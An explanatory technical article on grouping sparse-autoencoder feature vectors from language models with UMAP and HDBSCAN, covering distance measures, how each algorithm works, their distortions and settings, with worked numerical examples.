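# Clusters of Interpretability Feature Vectors: How They Are Found with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and How to Judge Them

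## What are feature vectors, and why do researchers group them?

Feature vectors are directions in the internal space of a neural network. Researchers extract them because each seems to stand for something recognisable, such as a city, a programming language or a grammatical form. Current extraction methods produce thousands or millions of them, so researchers often sort them into groups. Much of this sorting uses two general-purpose algorithms. UMAP maps points from many dimensions into a few, and HDBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together. Researchers tend to call the resulting groups feature families. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its inner workings.

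### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has an activation, a list of numbers that holds the current state of the computation. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and in the small version of GPT-2, n is 768.

The individual entries of that list, which in some layers are the network's neurons, are poor units of study because a single one can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A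 space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has many more at nearly right angles. Concepts assigned to these directions interfere with one another slightly, but the network can still represent them well if few are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this packing. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature. The encoder computes how active feature i is on an activation x:

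fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector of weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds up the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In this sum, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space, b is a constant vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on each token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a heavier penalty makes the activity sparser and the reconstruction worse. The dictionary therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the model.

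In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that the features do not capture and that clustering them cannot reveal. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, so an analyst who does not remove it will cluster it with the rest.

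Each feature has two vectors. The encoder weights wᵢ determine when the feature fires, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Researchers who cluster features by direction normally use the decoder vector scaled to length one, which Templeton and colleagues call the feature vector. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical reason for this choice. The paper looks for features that add to the activation within similar subspaces, and the decoder shows this directly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) goes further. It notes that two features can have different encoders and similar decoders, and concludes that decoder similarity directly measures shared meaning. That conclusion is too strong, because two features can share a direction and have little else in common.

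### Cosine similarity and distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For vectors of length one it is simply u · v, and the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance follows from it:

‖u − v‖² = u · u + v · v − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

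The distance is therefore the square root of 2 − 2cos. Clustering software often offers an alternative, cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine.

| Cosine | Angle | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 180° | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Both distances put a feature's neighbours in the same order, but they space them differently. When cosine similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the cosine distance triples, while the Euclidean distance grows by a factor of only 1.7. The spacing affects any method that uses the gaps between points, so a report of clusters should name the distance used to find them.

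A cosine of 0.7 is very high in high dimensions, since two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 0.7 as its threshold for treating features from two separately trained SAEs as the same feature. Other work links features at 0.5, and both thresholds are chosen by convention.

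### Four things to compare

Comparing decoder vectors is only one way to judge whether two features are similar. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) list four ways in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* and warn that the four can give conflicting results.

Comparing decoder vectors takes the least computation because it requires only the SAE's weights. Comparing activation patterns requires running the model over a body of text and recording when each feature fires. The similarity of features j and k is then the average of fⱼfₖ divided by the square root of the product of the averages of fⱼ² and fₖ². It is 0 if the two never fire together and 1 if their activities always rise and fall in proportion. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls groups of this kind "feature families", in which child features fire alongside a more general parent. Comparing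 effects on output takes more work. The researcher removes one feature's contribution, runs the rest of the model, records how the output changes, and compares the changes that different features cause. Researchers can also compare written explanations of the features, using a text model to turn each explanation into a vector (an embedding) and then comparing those vectors.

Two features can belong together when grouped by effect but not when grouped by activation pattern. For example, Bricken and colleagues found several features for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. One fires mostly on the letters and another mostly on the digits, so their activation patterns have little in common, but both make largely the same next tokens more likely. The main difference in their effects is that the digit feature does less to make another digit likely, probably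 because the tokenizer would already have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other. In one of their constructions, two features share a single direction, but one fires on weak signals and the other on strong ones, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In another, two features at right angles always fire together. A further construction is more worrying for anyone who wants to intervene on a group of features. In it, two decoder vectors share a large component, and each also has a small component with the opposite sign to the other's. If the small component is a tenth the size of the shared one, their cosine is 0.98. Yet if the shared component has no effect on later layers, the two features push the output in opposite directions.

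These results show that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) offers some reassuring evidence from two GPT-2 SAEs. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity and activation similarity were closely related (R² = 0.87). This figure does not cover pairs below 0.5, which would include more loosely related features.

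*Feature Lottery?* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It followed a 2,048-feature SAE through training and found that decoder vectors matched almost perfectly from one checkpoint to the next, and still matched at a cosine of 0.895 between the random start and the finished SAE. It concludes that decoder vectors can match almost perfectly even when the features' activation patterns are unrelated. One of its explanations, that training moved the decoder vectors very little, fits the numbers better than the other, that any two large sets of random directions pair off closely. The second explanation cannot be right at this size, since the nearest of 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.12. If training did move the vectors very little, part of a decoder's geometry may be left over from its random start.

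### Automatic interpretation

Researchers can't label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually does it. In automatic interpretation, the researcher collects texts on which a feature is active, commonly those that activate it most, and asks the language model for a short label that explains the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual check, in which the language model receives only the label and predicts where the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's true activity.

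The labels are often poor. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them by having a language model write ten sentences from each label and counting how many brought the feature above half its recorded maximum activation. For the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, 16% to 38% of the sentences did so across three models. One feature that responds to the Dart programming language was labelled as being about web development and coding syntax, and a text written to fit that label did not activate it. The paper promotes a rival method, but the test is fair. *SAGE* (2025) adds that labels written in a single pass tend to miss features that respond to several distinct patterns.

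Vague labels also distort any grouping that relies on text embeddings of those labels. He and colleagues took 2,000 features from the model Llama-3.1-8B, found the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder vectors, and counted how many were also in the 10% with the most similar labels. If label similarity were unrelated to vector similarity, the share would be 10%. It was 15.92% with Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.66% with labels from a stronger language model. In one such pair, a feature for HTML and CSS and a feature for database migration code both had default labels beginning with "Technical terms related to", which was enough to make the labels count as similar.

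### Why group features at all

The most obvious reason to group features is that there are too many to read one by one. Templeton and colleagues describe exploring millions of features as an open problem. Smaller dictionaries have the same problem, so *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to map 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, and colours them by cluster. *ConceptViz* (2025), a browsing tool, sorts each dictionary into 10, 30 and 90 groups so that users can zoom in in stages.

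Researchers can also name a whole group. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a language model 20 explanations drawn at random from a cluster and asks for one name that covers the cluster. A named group can then be used to measure a concept. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores how strongly a prompt expresses a concept by the share of a cluster's features that fire on the prompt. This score is less reliable if some of those features concern other concepts.

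Another reason is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger SAE replace one feature in a smaller SAE. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a toy example with three underlying directions for pet, cat and dog. An SAE with two features learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, while an SAE with three learns each direction separately. If the underlying directions are at right angles, the two blends have a cosine of 0.5, but the separate cat and dog features have a cosine of 0. How close split features stay therefore depends on whether each keeps part of what they have in common.

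Splitting makes it harder to steer a model, that is, to change its output by setting features to chosen values. Templeton and colleagues fixed one Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When a concept is spread over eleven features, changing one of them may affect only a narrow part of the concept. A reliable group would let a researcher adjust the whole concept at once. However, Templeton and colleagues steered with single features, so their experiments do not show that groups work this way.

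Grouping might also recover a larger unit that the SAE has split across several features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) linked Mistral-7B features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, then measured how many dimensions were needed to capture 80% of the variance in each group. The median group had 1.67 times as many features as dimensions, which the paper takes as a sign of shared structure spread over several features. But part of that ratio comes from the 80% cutoff, because vectors at right angles to each other, with no shared structure, would already score about 1.25.

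### Three meanings of "cluster"

When a researcher reports a cluster of features, the word can carry three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the features point in nearby directions, which anyone can check by computing the cosines between them. Features can be close in this sense without forming a group with a clear boundary. For example, if five features are spaced 20 degrees apart along an arc, neighbours have a cosine of 0.94 but the two ends have a cosine of only 0.17, and the even spacing leaves no natural place to divide them.

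A stronger claim is that the features form a separate dense group, with emptier space around it. This claim depends on the points outside the group as much as those inside. Neighbourhoods differ in how clearly they separate into such groups. Templeton and colleagues saw distinct clusters around an immunology feature, but around a feature for inner conflict they saw themed regions that did not separate cleanly.

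The strongest claim is that the model uses the group as a unit. The arrangement of decoder vectors cannot establish this, because the claim concerns what happens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues tested it for single features by intervention. When they set a feature for Arabic script to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. To test a group, researchers would switch its members off or on together and compare the result with that of doing the same to an equally large set of unrelated features. The term "feature family" usually implies something close to this strongest claim, but clustering decoder vectors provides evidence only for the two weaker ones.

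## How does UMAP arrange feature vectors, and what does it distort?

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) places feature vectors on a map, usually a two-dimensional one. It keeps most features near their original nearest neighbours but loses other information in the process. As described in *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), the method first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then places the points on the map so that strongly linked points end up close together.

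### The neighbour graph

For each feature i, UMAP finds the k nearest other features under a chosen distance D. It converts each of these distances into a weight between 0 and 1:

p(i→j) = exp(−max(0, D(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. The number σᵢ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. UMAP picks σᵢ separately for each feature so that the feature's k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 3.91 when k is 15.

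This local rescaling in effect gives each feature its own distance scale. Suppose k is 3, and feature A has neighbours at cosine distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, while feature B has neighbours at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. A is in a tight group and B is nearly alone. But for both features, the third neighbour is twice as far beyond the nearest neighbour as the second is, so both get the same three weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

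The weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i, because the two features have different rulers and one may not be among the other's k neighbours at all. UMAP merges the two weights into one:

p(i, j) = p(i→j) + p(j→i) − p(i→j) p(j→i)

If the weights are probabilities that a link exists, the combined weight is the probability that at least one of the two links exists. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. McInnes and colleagues derive the rule from fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a set to a degree, so people often call the weights fuzzy edge weights.

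### The layout

UMAP then needs a matching measure of closeness on the map. For two points at map distance r, it uses

q(i, j) = 1 / (1 + a r²ᵇ)

where a and b are constants that depend on a setting described below. Good positions are those that make the q values resemble the p values, which UMAP measures with a cross-entropy loss:

loss = Σ [ p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of features. Its first term pulls linked features together and its second pushes unlinked features apart. UMAP usually starts from a rough arrangement computed from the graph, then improves it in many small steps. Each step pulls a linked pair together and pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen points.

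### Settings for display and for clustering

The UMAP documentation's *Basic UMAP Parameters* gives the defaults below and suggests 10 or 50 map dimensions for density-based clustering. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, from the same documentation, gives the suggested n_neighbors and min_dist.

| Setting | Default | What it controls | Choice for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_neighbors | 15 | The number of neighbours, k | Higher, such as 30 |
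| min_dist | 0.1 | How tightly points can pack on the map | 0 |
| n_components | 2 | The number of map dimensions | Often 10 or more |
| metric | Euclidean | The distance D between original vectors | Cosine, or Euclidean on unit-length vectors |
| random seed | None | Random choices in the search and layout | Fix one, then try others |

The number of neighbours, set by n_neighbors, matters most. With few neighbours, UMAP picks up fine detail, including detail that exists only by chance. The documentation shows this with 800 points drawn at random from a four-dimensional cube, so the data contains no groups. With n_neighbors at 2, the map breaks into short chains and single points. At 20, it gives a fairly good overall view of the cube. The documentation therefore recommends a higher value for clustering.

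More neighbours can force small families of features to link to outsiders, and many proposed families are small. No weight can exceed 1, so a feature in a family of m can have a total weight of at most m − 1 from links within the family. With 15 neighbours, each feature's weights must add up to 3.91, so a family of four or fewer has to link to outsiders, however isolated it is. With 200 neighbours the total is 7.64, so the same is true of any family of eight or fewer, which would include one with a feature for each day of the week.

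The min_dist setting determines a and b. A value of 0 lets points pack tightly, which makes dense regions easier to find but harder to read on a plot. The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance changes only the weights if all vectors have length one, but it can matter a great deal if their lengths differ. The seed fixes the random choices, so the same code can return the same map, but another seed could give a different one.

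### What the map does not preserve

Distances between groups on a UMAP map mean little. If neither of two features is among the other's k nearest, their p is 0, whether they just missed the list or point in opposite directions. The loss is lower when such a pair lies apart, but it barely depends on how far apart. If a and b are both 1, a pair at map distance 10 adds 0.010 to the loss and a pair at distance 20 adds 0.002. The gap between two groups therefore depends mainly on the starting arrangement and on any chains of neighbours that connect them.

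UMAP also discards most information about density, as features A and B showed. McInnes and colleagues designed it to do this. They assume that the data are spread evenly over some underlying surface, and rescale distances around each point to make that true. Because the rescaling removes differences in spread, a tight group of 50 features and a loose group of 50 can cover similar areas on the map, so the size of a group there is misleading.

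These losses matter a great deal if HDBSCAN runs on the map, because HDBSCAN finds clusters by comparing how densely points are packed, and UMAP's layout has partly created that density. Isolated features are a particular problem. HDBSCAN can leave them out of every cluster, but UMAP has already linked each one to its nearest neighbour with the maximum weight of 1, even if the two are almost at right angles. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes densMAP, a variant that aims to preserve density. densMAP may suit HDBSCAN better, though it would also keep some of the sparseness that people use UMAP to remove.

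### False groups, split groups and merged groups

The strongest results on false groups concern t-SNE, an older mapping method that also works by matching neighbours. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none. They prove that a t-SNE map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as one likes. Starting from measurements of 2,638 cells, they also made an artificial dataset with far weaker separation than the original but an almost indistinguishable t-SNE map.

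Conversely, nearly identical data can give very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew strikingly different maps. In another test, two groups were clearly visible until the researchers added a single point at the mean of the data. In high dimensions, such a central point can be closer to every other point than those points are to each other.

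UMAP's formula has a similar weakness. If every distance D becomes C + εD, where C and ε are positive constants, then subtracting ρᵢ removes C and dividing by σᵢ removes ε. The weights do not change, so UMAP draws the same map if the seed is the same. With a large C and a tiny ε, all the points are almost equally far apart, yet the map still shows the same groups.

This matters for SAEs because unrelated feature vectors are almost equally far apart. Random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically have Euclidean distances between 1.39 and 1.44. Trained features also have some much closer neighbours, so many of the groups on a map may be real. But the map alone doesn't show whether a group's members have cosines of 0.9 with each other or are only slightly closer to each other than to everything else.

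UMAP can also split real groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) tested it with the default 15 neighbours on a labelled dataset of nerve-fibre tracts, and one large class broke into several sub-clusters. To diagnose such splits, the paper checks the neighbour graph as well as the map. Precision measures how many links stay within a class, and recall measures how well those links hold the class together. High precision with low recall suggests that n_neighbors is too low. If recall is high but the class still looks broken on the map, the layout caused the split. In one such case in the paper, a visual artefact appeared in one map but not in another made with the same settings.

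This check needs labels known to be correct, which are hard to get for SAE features. Automatic explanations could supply labels, but many are vague, and a class that appears split might just have a label that is too broad.

### Does UMAP preserve global linear structure?

UMAP does not generally preserve global linear structure, though some work on clustering SAE features justifies using it by claiming that it preserves this as well as local nonlinear structure. A linear map keeps parallel differences parallel, so if the step from "cat" to "cats" matches the step from "dog" to "dogs" in the original space, the two steps still match after the map. UMAP's loss does not compare such steps. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP's axes have no specific meaning, unlike those of principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method whose axes are the directions of greatest variance. They add that UMAP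 may not be the best choice for anyone mainly interested in global structure.

McInnes and colleagues argue, plausibly, that UMAP keeps more of the data's overall arrangement than t-SNE does. On MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, UMAP places 0 and 1 at far corners of the map and groups 4, 7 and 9 together. But this evidence is mostly visual, and the result for ten digits may not extend to thousands of features.

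Some practitioners recommend replacing UMAP with PaCMAP, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, designed to preserve both local and global structure. PaCMAP starts from a PCA layout and uses three kinds of pairs. It pulls near neighbours together and pushes randomly chosen non-neighbours apart, as UMAP does. It also pulls together "mid-near" pairs, which it finds by drawing six random points and taking the second closest. With r as the map distance and s = r² + 1, the three costs are:

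- near pairs: s / (10 + s)
- mid-near pairs: s / (10,000 + s)
- further pairs: 1 / (1 + s)

PaCMAP gives the mid-near pairs a starting weight of 1,000 and lowers it to 3 over the first 100 steps. This sets the broad arrangement early. After step 200 their weight is 0, and PaCMAP refines only local detail.

Wang and colleagues compare t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP on a three-dimensional model of a mammoth. t-SNE breaks it into false clusters, and UMAP does better but still has trouble preserving the overall shape. PaCMAP seems to keep both the shape and details such as the toes. On MNIST, where the overall arrangement matters less, PaCMAP is about as good as UMAP.

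It is less clear how much PaCMAP would help with feature vectors. The mammoth has an obvious overall shape, but most pairs of features are nearly at right angles. Among six random directions in 768 dimensions, the second closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of only about 0.02, so a mid-near pair would carry little information unless the features have some broad structure. PaCMAP also doesn't solve the density problem for HDBSCAN, because it rescales distances around each point when it picks neighbours and gives all near pairs the same weight. Any replacement for UMAP may also be limited. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck and colleagues that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

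### UMAP maps of SAE features

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that UMAP maps of SAE features separate similar features and put unrelated ones together, because they squeeze thousands of dimensions into two. The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They mapped only the features whose written explanations matched a list of concepts. One list had 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals.

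One study used Ball Mapper alongside UMAP. Ball Mapper covers the original vectors with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. Unlike a UMAP map, its graph doesn't depend on fitting the features into two dimensions. In one example, two features for "music album" were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted the distance between them. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two major clusters of everyday concepts where Ball Mapper showed several smaller ones.

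The music example is good evidence that the distortion occurs, because anyone can check nearest neighbours in the original space. But Yan and colleagues give only a few examples and no overall measure of distortion, so it is unclear how common such errors are. The several smaller clusters are weaker evidence. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Smaller balls overlap less, so this limit could cause some of the fragmentation.

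*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) offers some evidence in UMAP's favour, suggesting that it does not produce equally sharp clusters from every set of features. The paper mapped features from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, first to four dimensions and then to two. Features from a modified dictionary method formed clear clusters that largely matched families researchers had already proposed, while those from a standard SAE formed much fuzzier ones. However, the two maps used different distances in the first step, which could also have affected how sharp the clusters looked. The second step is also questionable because it used cosine similarity on the four-dimensional map, which measures angles from the map's origin. That origin is arbitrary, since moving the whole map changes the angles but leaves UMAP's loss the same.

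### Where to cluster

Researchers can combine UMAP with clustering in three main ways. They can cluster the original vectors and use UMAP only to draw the result, use UMAP to reduce the vectors to roughly 5 to 50 dimensions before clustering, or cluster the points on a two-dimensional UMAP map.

The main argument for reducing dimensions before clustering is that high-dimensional data are sparse. A density-based method needs many points close together, and a few thousand features spread over hundreds of dimensions are rarely close enough. The UMAP documentation demonstrates this on MNIST images of handwritten digits by running HDBSCAN with the same settings on a 50-dimensional PCA version and a two-dimensional UMAP version. It scores the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for groups that match the true digits.

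| Input to HDBSCAN | Share of images clustered | Score, all images | Score, clustered images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 50 dimensions | 17% | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| UMAP, 2 dimensions | 99% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

This is a large improvement, but it may not hold for SAE features. Every MNIST image is one of ten digits, so leaving one unclustered is always a mistake, whereas a feature may belong to no family, in which case leaving it out is correct. The test also changed both the method and the number of dimensions, so it does not show how well HDBSCAN would have done on a 50-dimensional UMAP embedding.

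Results on other data are less encouraging. Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, reduced 59,077 images from semiconductor manufacturing to 20 numbers each, mapped them to two dimensions with UMAP, and ran HDBSCAN. Although HDBSCAN left only 2% to 7% of the images unclustered and produced similar clusters from run to run, it did not put either of two known fault types in its own cluster.

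The UMAP documentation calls clustering after UMAP "somewhat controversial" and warns that UMAP can split a real cluster. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes UMAP as state of the art for detecting clusters but warns that careless use produces false structures and too many clusters.

Using 5 to 50 dimensions reduces some of these risks, because a layout with more room is less likely to force unrelated groups together. But the extra dimensions do not bring back the original densities, because UMAP rescales the distances when it builds the graph, before the number of map dimensions matters. Clustering the two-dimensional map carries the most risk. The clusters will match the visible islands on the plot, but that match gives false reassurance because both come from the same layout.

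Clustering the original vectors avoids these problems because any distortion from UMAP then affects only the picture. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) clusters before embedding as a general approach to visualisation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, maps decoder vectors with UMAP to explore them but does not use the map to define groups. However, it proposes comparing the maps of different models, which is risky because two maps can differ even when the features do not.

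Clustering the original vectors is the fairest test of whether feature vectors form dense groups, even if it leaves most features out of any cluster. Reducing the vectors with UMAP first is more useful for finding candidate groups, which researchers should then check in the original space. They can compare the cosines between a cluster's members with the cosines between those members and the nearest features outside it. If the two sets of cosines are similar, the boundary probably comes from UMAP. In 768 dimensions, a cluster whose members have cosines of only about 0.1 with each other is also suspect, because nearest neighbours in a large random set are that close.

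## How does HDBSCAN decide what is a cluster and what is noise?

Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) in 2013. It labels every point outside its clusters as noise. It needs only a distance between each pair of points, so it runs the same way on the original feature vectors and on UMAP coordinates.

The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library that implements the method, compares dense regions to islands in a sea. As the water rises, one landmass breaks into islands, which shrink, split and disappear. HDBSCAN records these changes and keeps the islands that were largest and lasted longest.

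### From distances to a tree

HDBSCAN first estimates how crowded the area around each feature is. The core distance of a feature x is its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour:

core(x) = D(x, k-th nearest neighbour of x)

A small core distance means a crowded area. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between each pair of features with their mutual reachability distance:

M(x, y) = max{core(x), core(y), D(x, y)}

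Two features in a crowded area usually keep their ordinary distance. HDBSCAN treats a feature in a sparse area as being at least its own core distance away from every other feature. The next step joins groups through their closest members, so without this adjustment one stray feature between two families could link them.

HDBSCAN next builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the features with the smallest total M. Removing these links from longest to shortest splits the features into smaller and smaller groups. The groups at each step are the same as if HDBSCAN had started by linking every pair, but for 16,384 features the tree needs only 16,383 links instead of about 134 million.

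### Which groups survive

Most of the breaks in this history are single features dropping off the edge of a group. HDBSCAN simplifies the history into a condensed tree using a setting called min_cluster_size, the fewest features a cluster can have. If a group splits and both parts reach this size, they become two new clusters. If only one part does, it continues as the same cluster, and the features in the other part have "fallen out". If neither part does, the cluster ends.

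HDBSCAN then scores each cluster in the condensed tree. It measures density as λ = 1/distance, so λ rises as the distance threshold falls. The persistence score of a cluster C is

S(C) = Σ (λₓ − λ_birth)

The sum runs over the features in C. λ_birth is the level at which C separates from its parent, and λₓ is the level at which feature x leaves C, either by falling out or because C splits or ends. A cluster scores highly if it has many features or if they stay together over a wide range of densities. Papers usually call this score "stability", which is misleading because the score comes from a single run and doesn't measure whether the same cluster would appear in another.

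The default selection rule, excess of mass, chooses the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score. It starts at the tips of the tree and works upwards, comparing each parent's score with the best total from the clusters inside it. If the inner clusters have the higher total, HDBSCAN keeps them and uses that total in the next comparison up the tree. Otherwise, the parent replaces them. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, explain the name by treating the data as a sample from a smooth density curve. In that view, a cluster's score estimates the area under the curve above the level where the cluster first appears, excluding the area that belongs to the clusters inside it.

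The alternative rule, leaf selection, skips the comparison and takes every cluster at the tips of the tree. Each of these is either a cluster that excess of mass would select or part of one, so leaf selection returns at least as many clusters and leaves at least as many features as noise. The hdbscan documentation recommends leaf selection when excess of mass returns one or two large clusters and a few small ones.

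### An example with ten features

Suppose an SAE has ten features in three groups:

- Group A has three features at a cosine distance of 0.2 from each other.
- Group B has three features at 0.3 from each other.
- Group C has four features at 0.25 from each other.

Suppose features A and B lie 0.5 apart, and feature C lies 0.9 from both. Let each feature's core distance be its distance to the second-nearest other feature, and let min_cluster_size be 3.

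Every feature has at least two others in its own group, so the core distances are 0.2 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.25 in C. These are all smaller than the distances between groups, so the mutual reachability distances here equal the original distances. The minimum spanning tree has nine links: two of 0.2, three of 0.25, two of 0.3, one of 0.5 between A and B, and one of 0.9 between C and the rest.

Removing the 0.9 link separates C from a six-feature cluster, AB. Removing the 0.5 link splits AB into A and B. Each group then stays connected until the threshold falls below its internal distance.

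| Cluster | Features | Appears at | Ends at | Persistence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 × (2.00 − 1.11) = 5.3 |
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 × (5.00 − 2.00) = 9.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 × (3.33 − 2.00) = 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 4 × (4.00 − 1.11) = 11.6 |

A and B together score 13.0, more than AB's 5.3, so excess of mass keeps them separate and adds C as the third cluster. Leaf selection gives the same result. B alone scores less than AB, so it stays a separate cluster only because A is so tight. The margin also depends on the distance used. With Euclidean distance, the same ten features give A and B a total of 2.6, compared with 1.5 for AB.

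### The settings

hdbscan's *API Reference* gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| min_cluster_size | 5 | The smallest group that counts as a cluster |
| min_samples | Same as min_cluster_size | The k in the core distance |
| cluster_selection_epsilon | 0 | The distance below which a cluster may not split |
| cluster_selection_method | Excess of mass | The selection rule |
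| allow_single_cluster | Off | Whether one cluster may contain everything |

Raising min_cluster_size also raises min_samples unless min_samples is set separately, which can surprise researchers. The hdbscan documentation shows the effect on 64-dimensional images of handwritten digits. With min_cluster_size at 15, HDBSCAN finds several clusters. At 60 it finds only two and labels most images as noise, although some of the lost clusters had more than 60 members. They were lost because min_samples had also risen to 60, which made HDBSCAN treat all but the most crowded images as farther apart. Raising min_cluster_size to 60 while keeping min_samples at 15 recovers most of the clusters, and lowering min_samples to 1 puts most of the images into clusters.

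Implementations also differ in whether min_samples counts the point itself. It does according to the API reference and the documentation of scikit-learn, another Python library with its own version of HDBSCAN. But *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_* (McInnes, Astels and Healy) looks up one more neighbour than min_samples, and the first is the point itself, so min_samples counts only the other points. The ten-feature example therefore needs a min_samples of 2 in hdbscan and 3 in a version that counts the point.

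HDBSCAN can miss a whole family of features even when the family meets the minimum cluster size. Suppose five features lie close together and far from everything else. With hdbscan's defaults, the minimum cluster size is five, and each feature's core distance is the distance to its fifth-nearest other feature. Each feature has only four others in its family, so its fifth-nearest is outside the family. HDBSCAN therefore treats the five features as being as far from each other as they are from that outside feature, and can't find the family.

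Malzer and Baum (2019) proposed the setting now called cluster_selection_epsilon in *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection*. They had about 2,800 GPS locations where a ride-sharing service had picked up or dropped off passengers, and they wanted to detect groups of only four or five points. With a minimum size of 4, HDBSCAN found the small groups along the streets but broke the area around the train station into a very large number of tiny clusters. A larger minimum would have joined the clusters around the station but lost the small groups. Their threshold keeps a cluster whole if it would split at a distance below the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

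The same problem can arise with features if one topic has hundreds of them close together and another has five. Malzer and Baum could use a street map or, in their other tests, known labels to help choose their threshold, but researchers rarely have an equivalent for features. A threshold of 0.3 has a clear meaning for cosine distances between the original vectors, where it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7, but not on a UMAP map, where distances are in arbitrary units.

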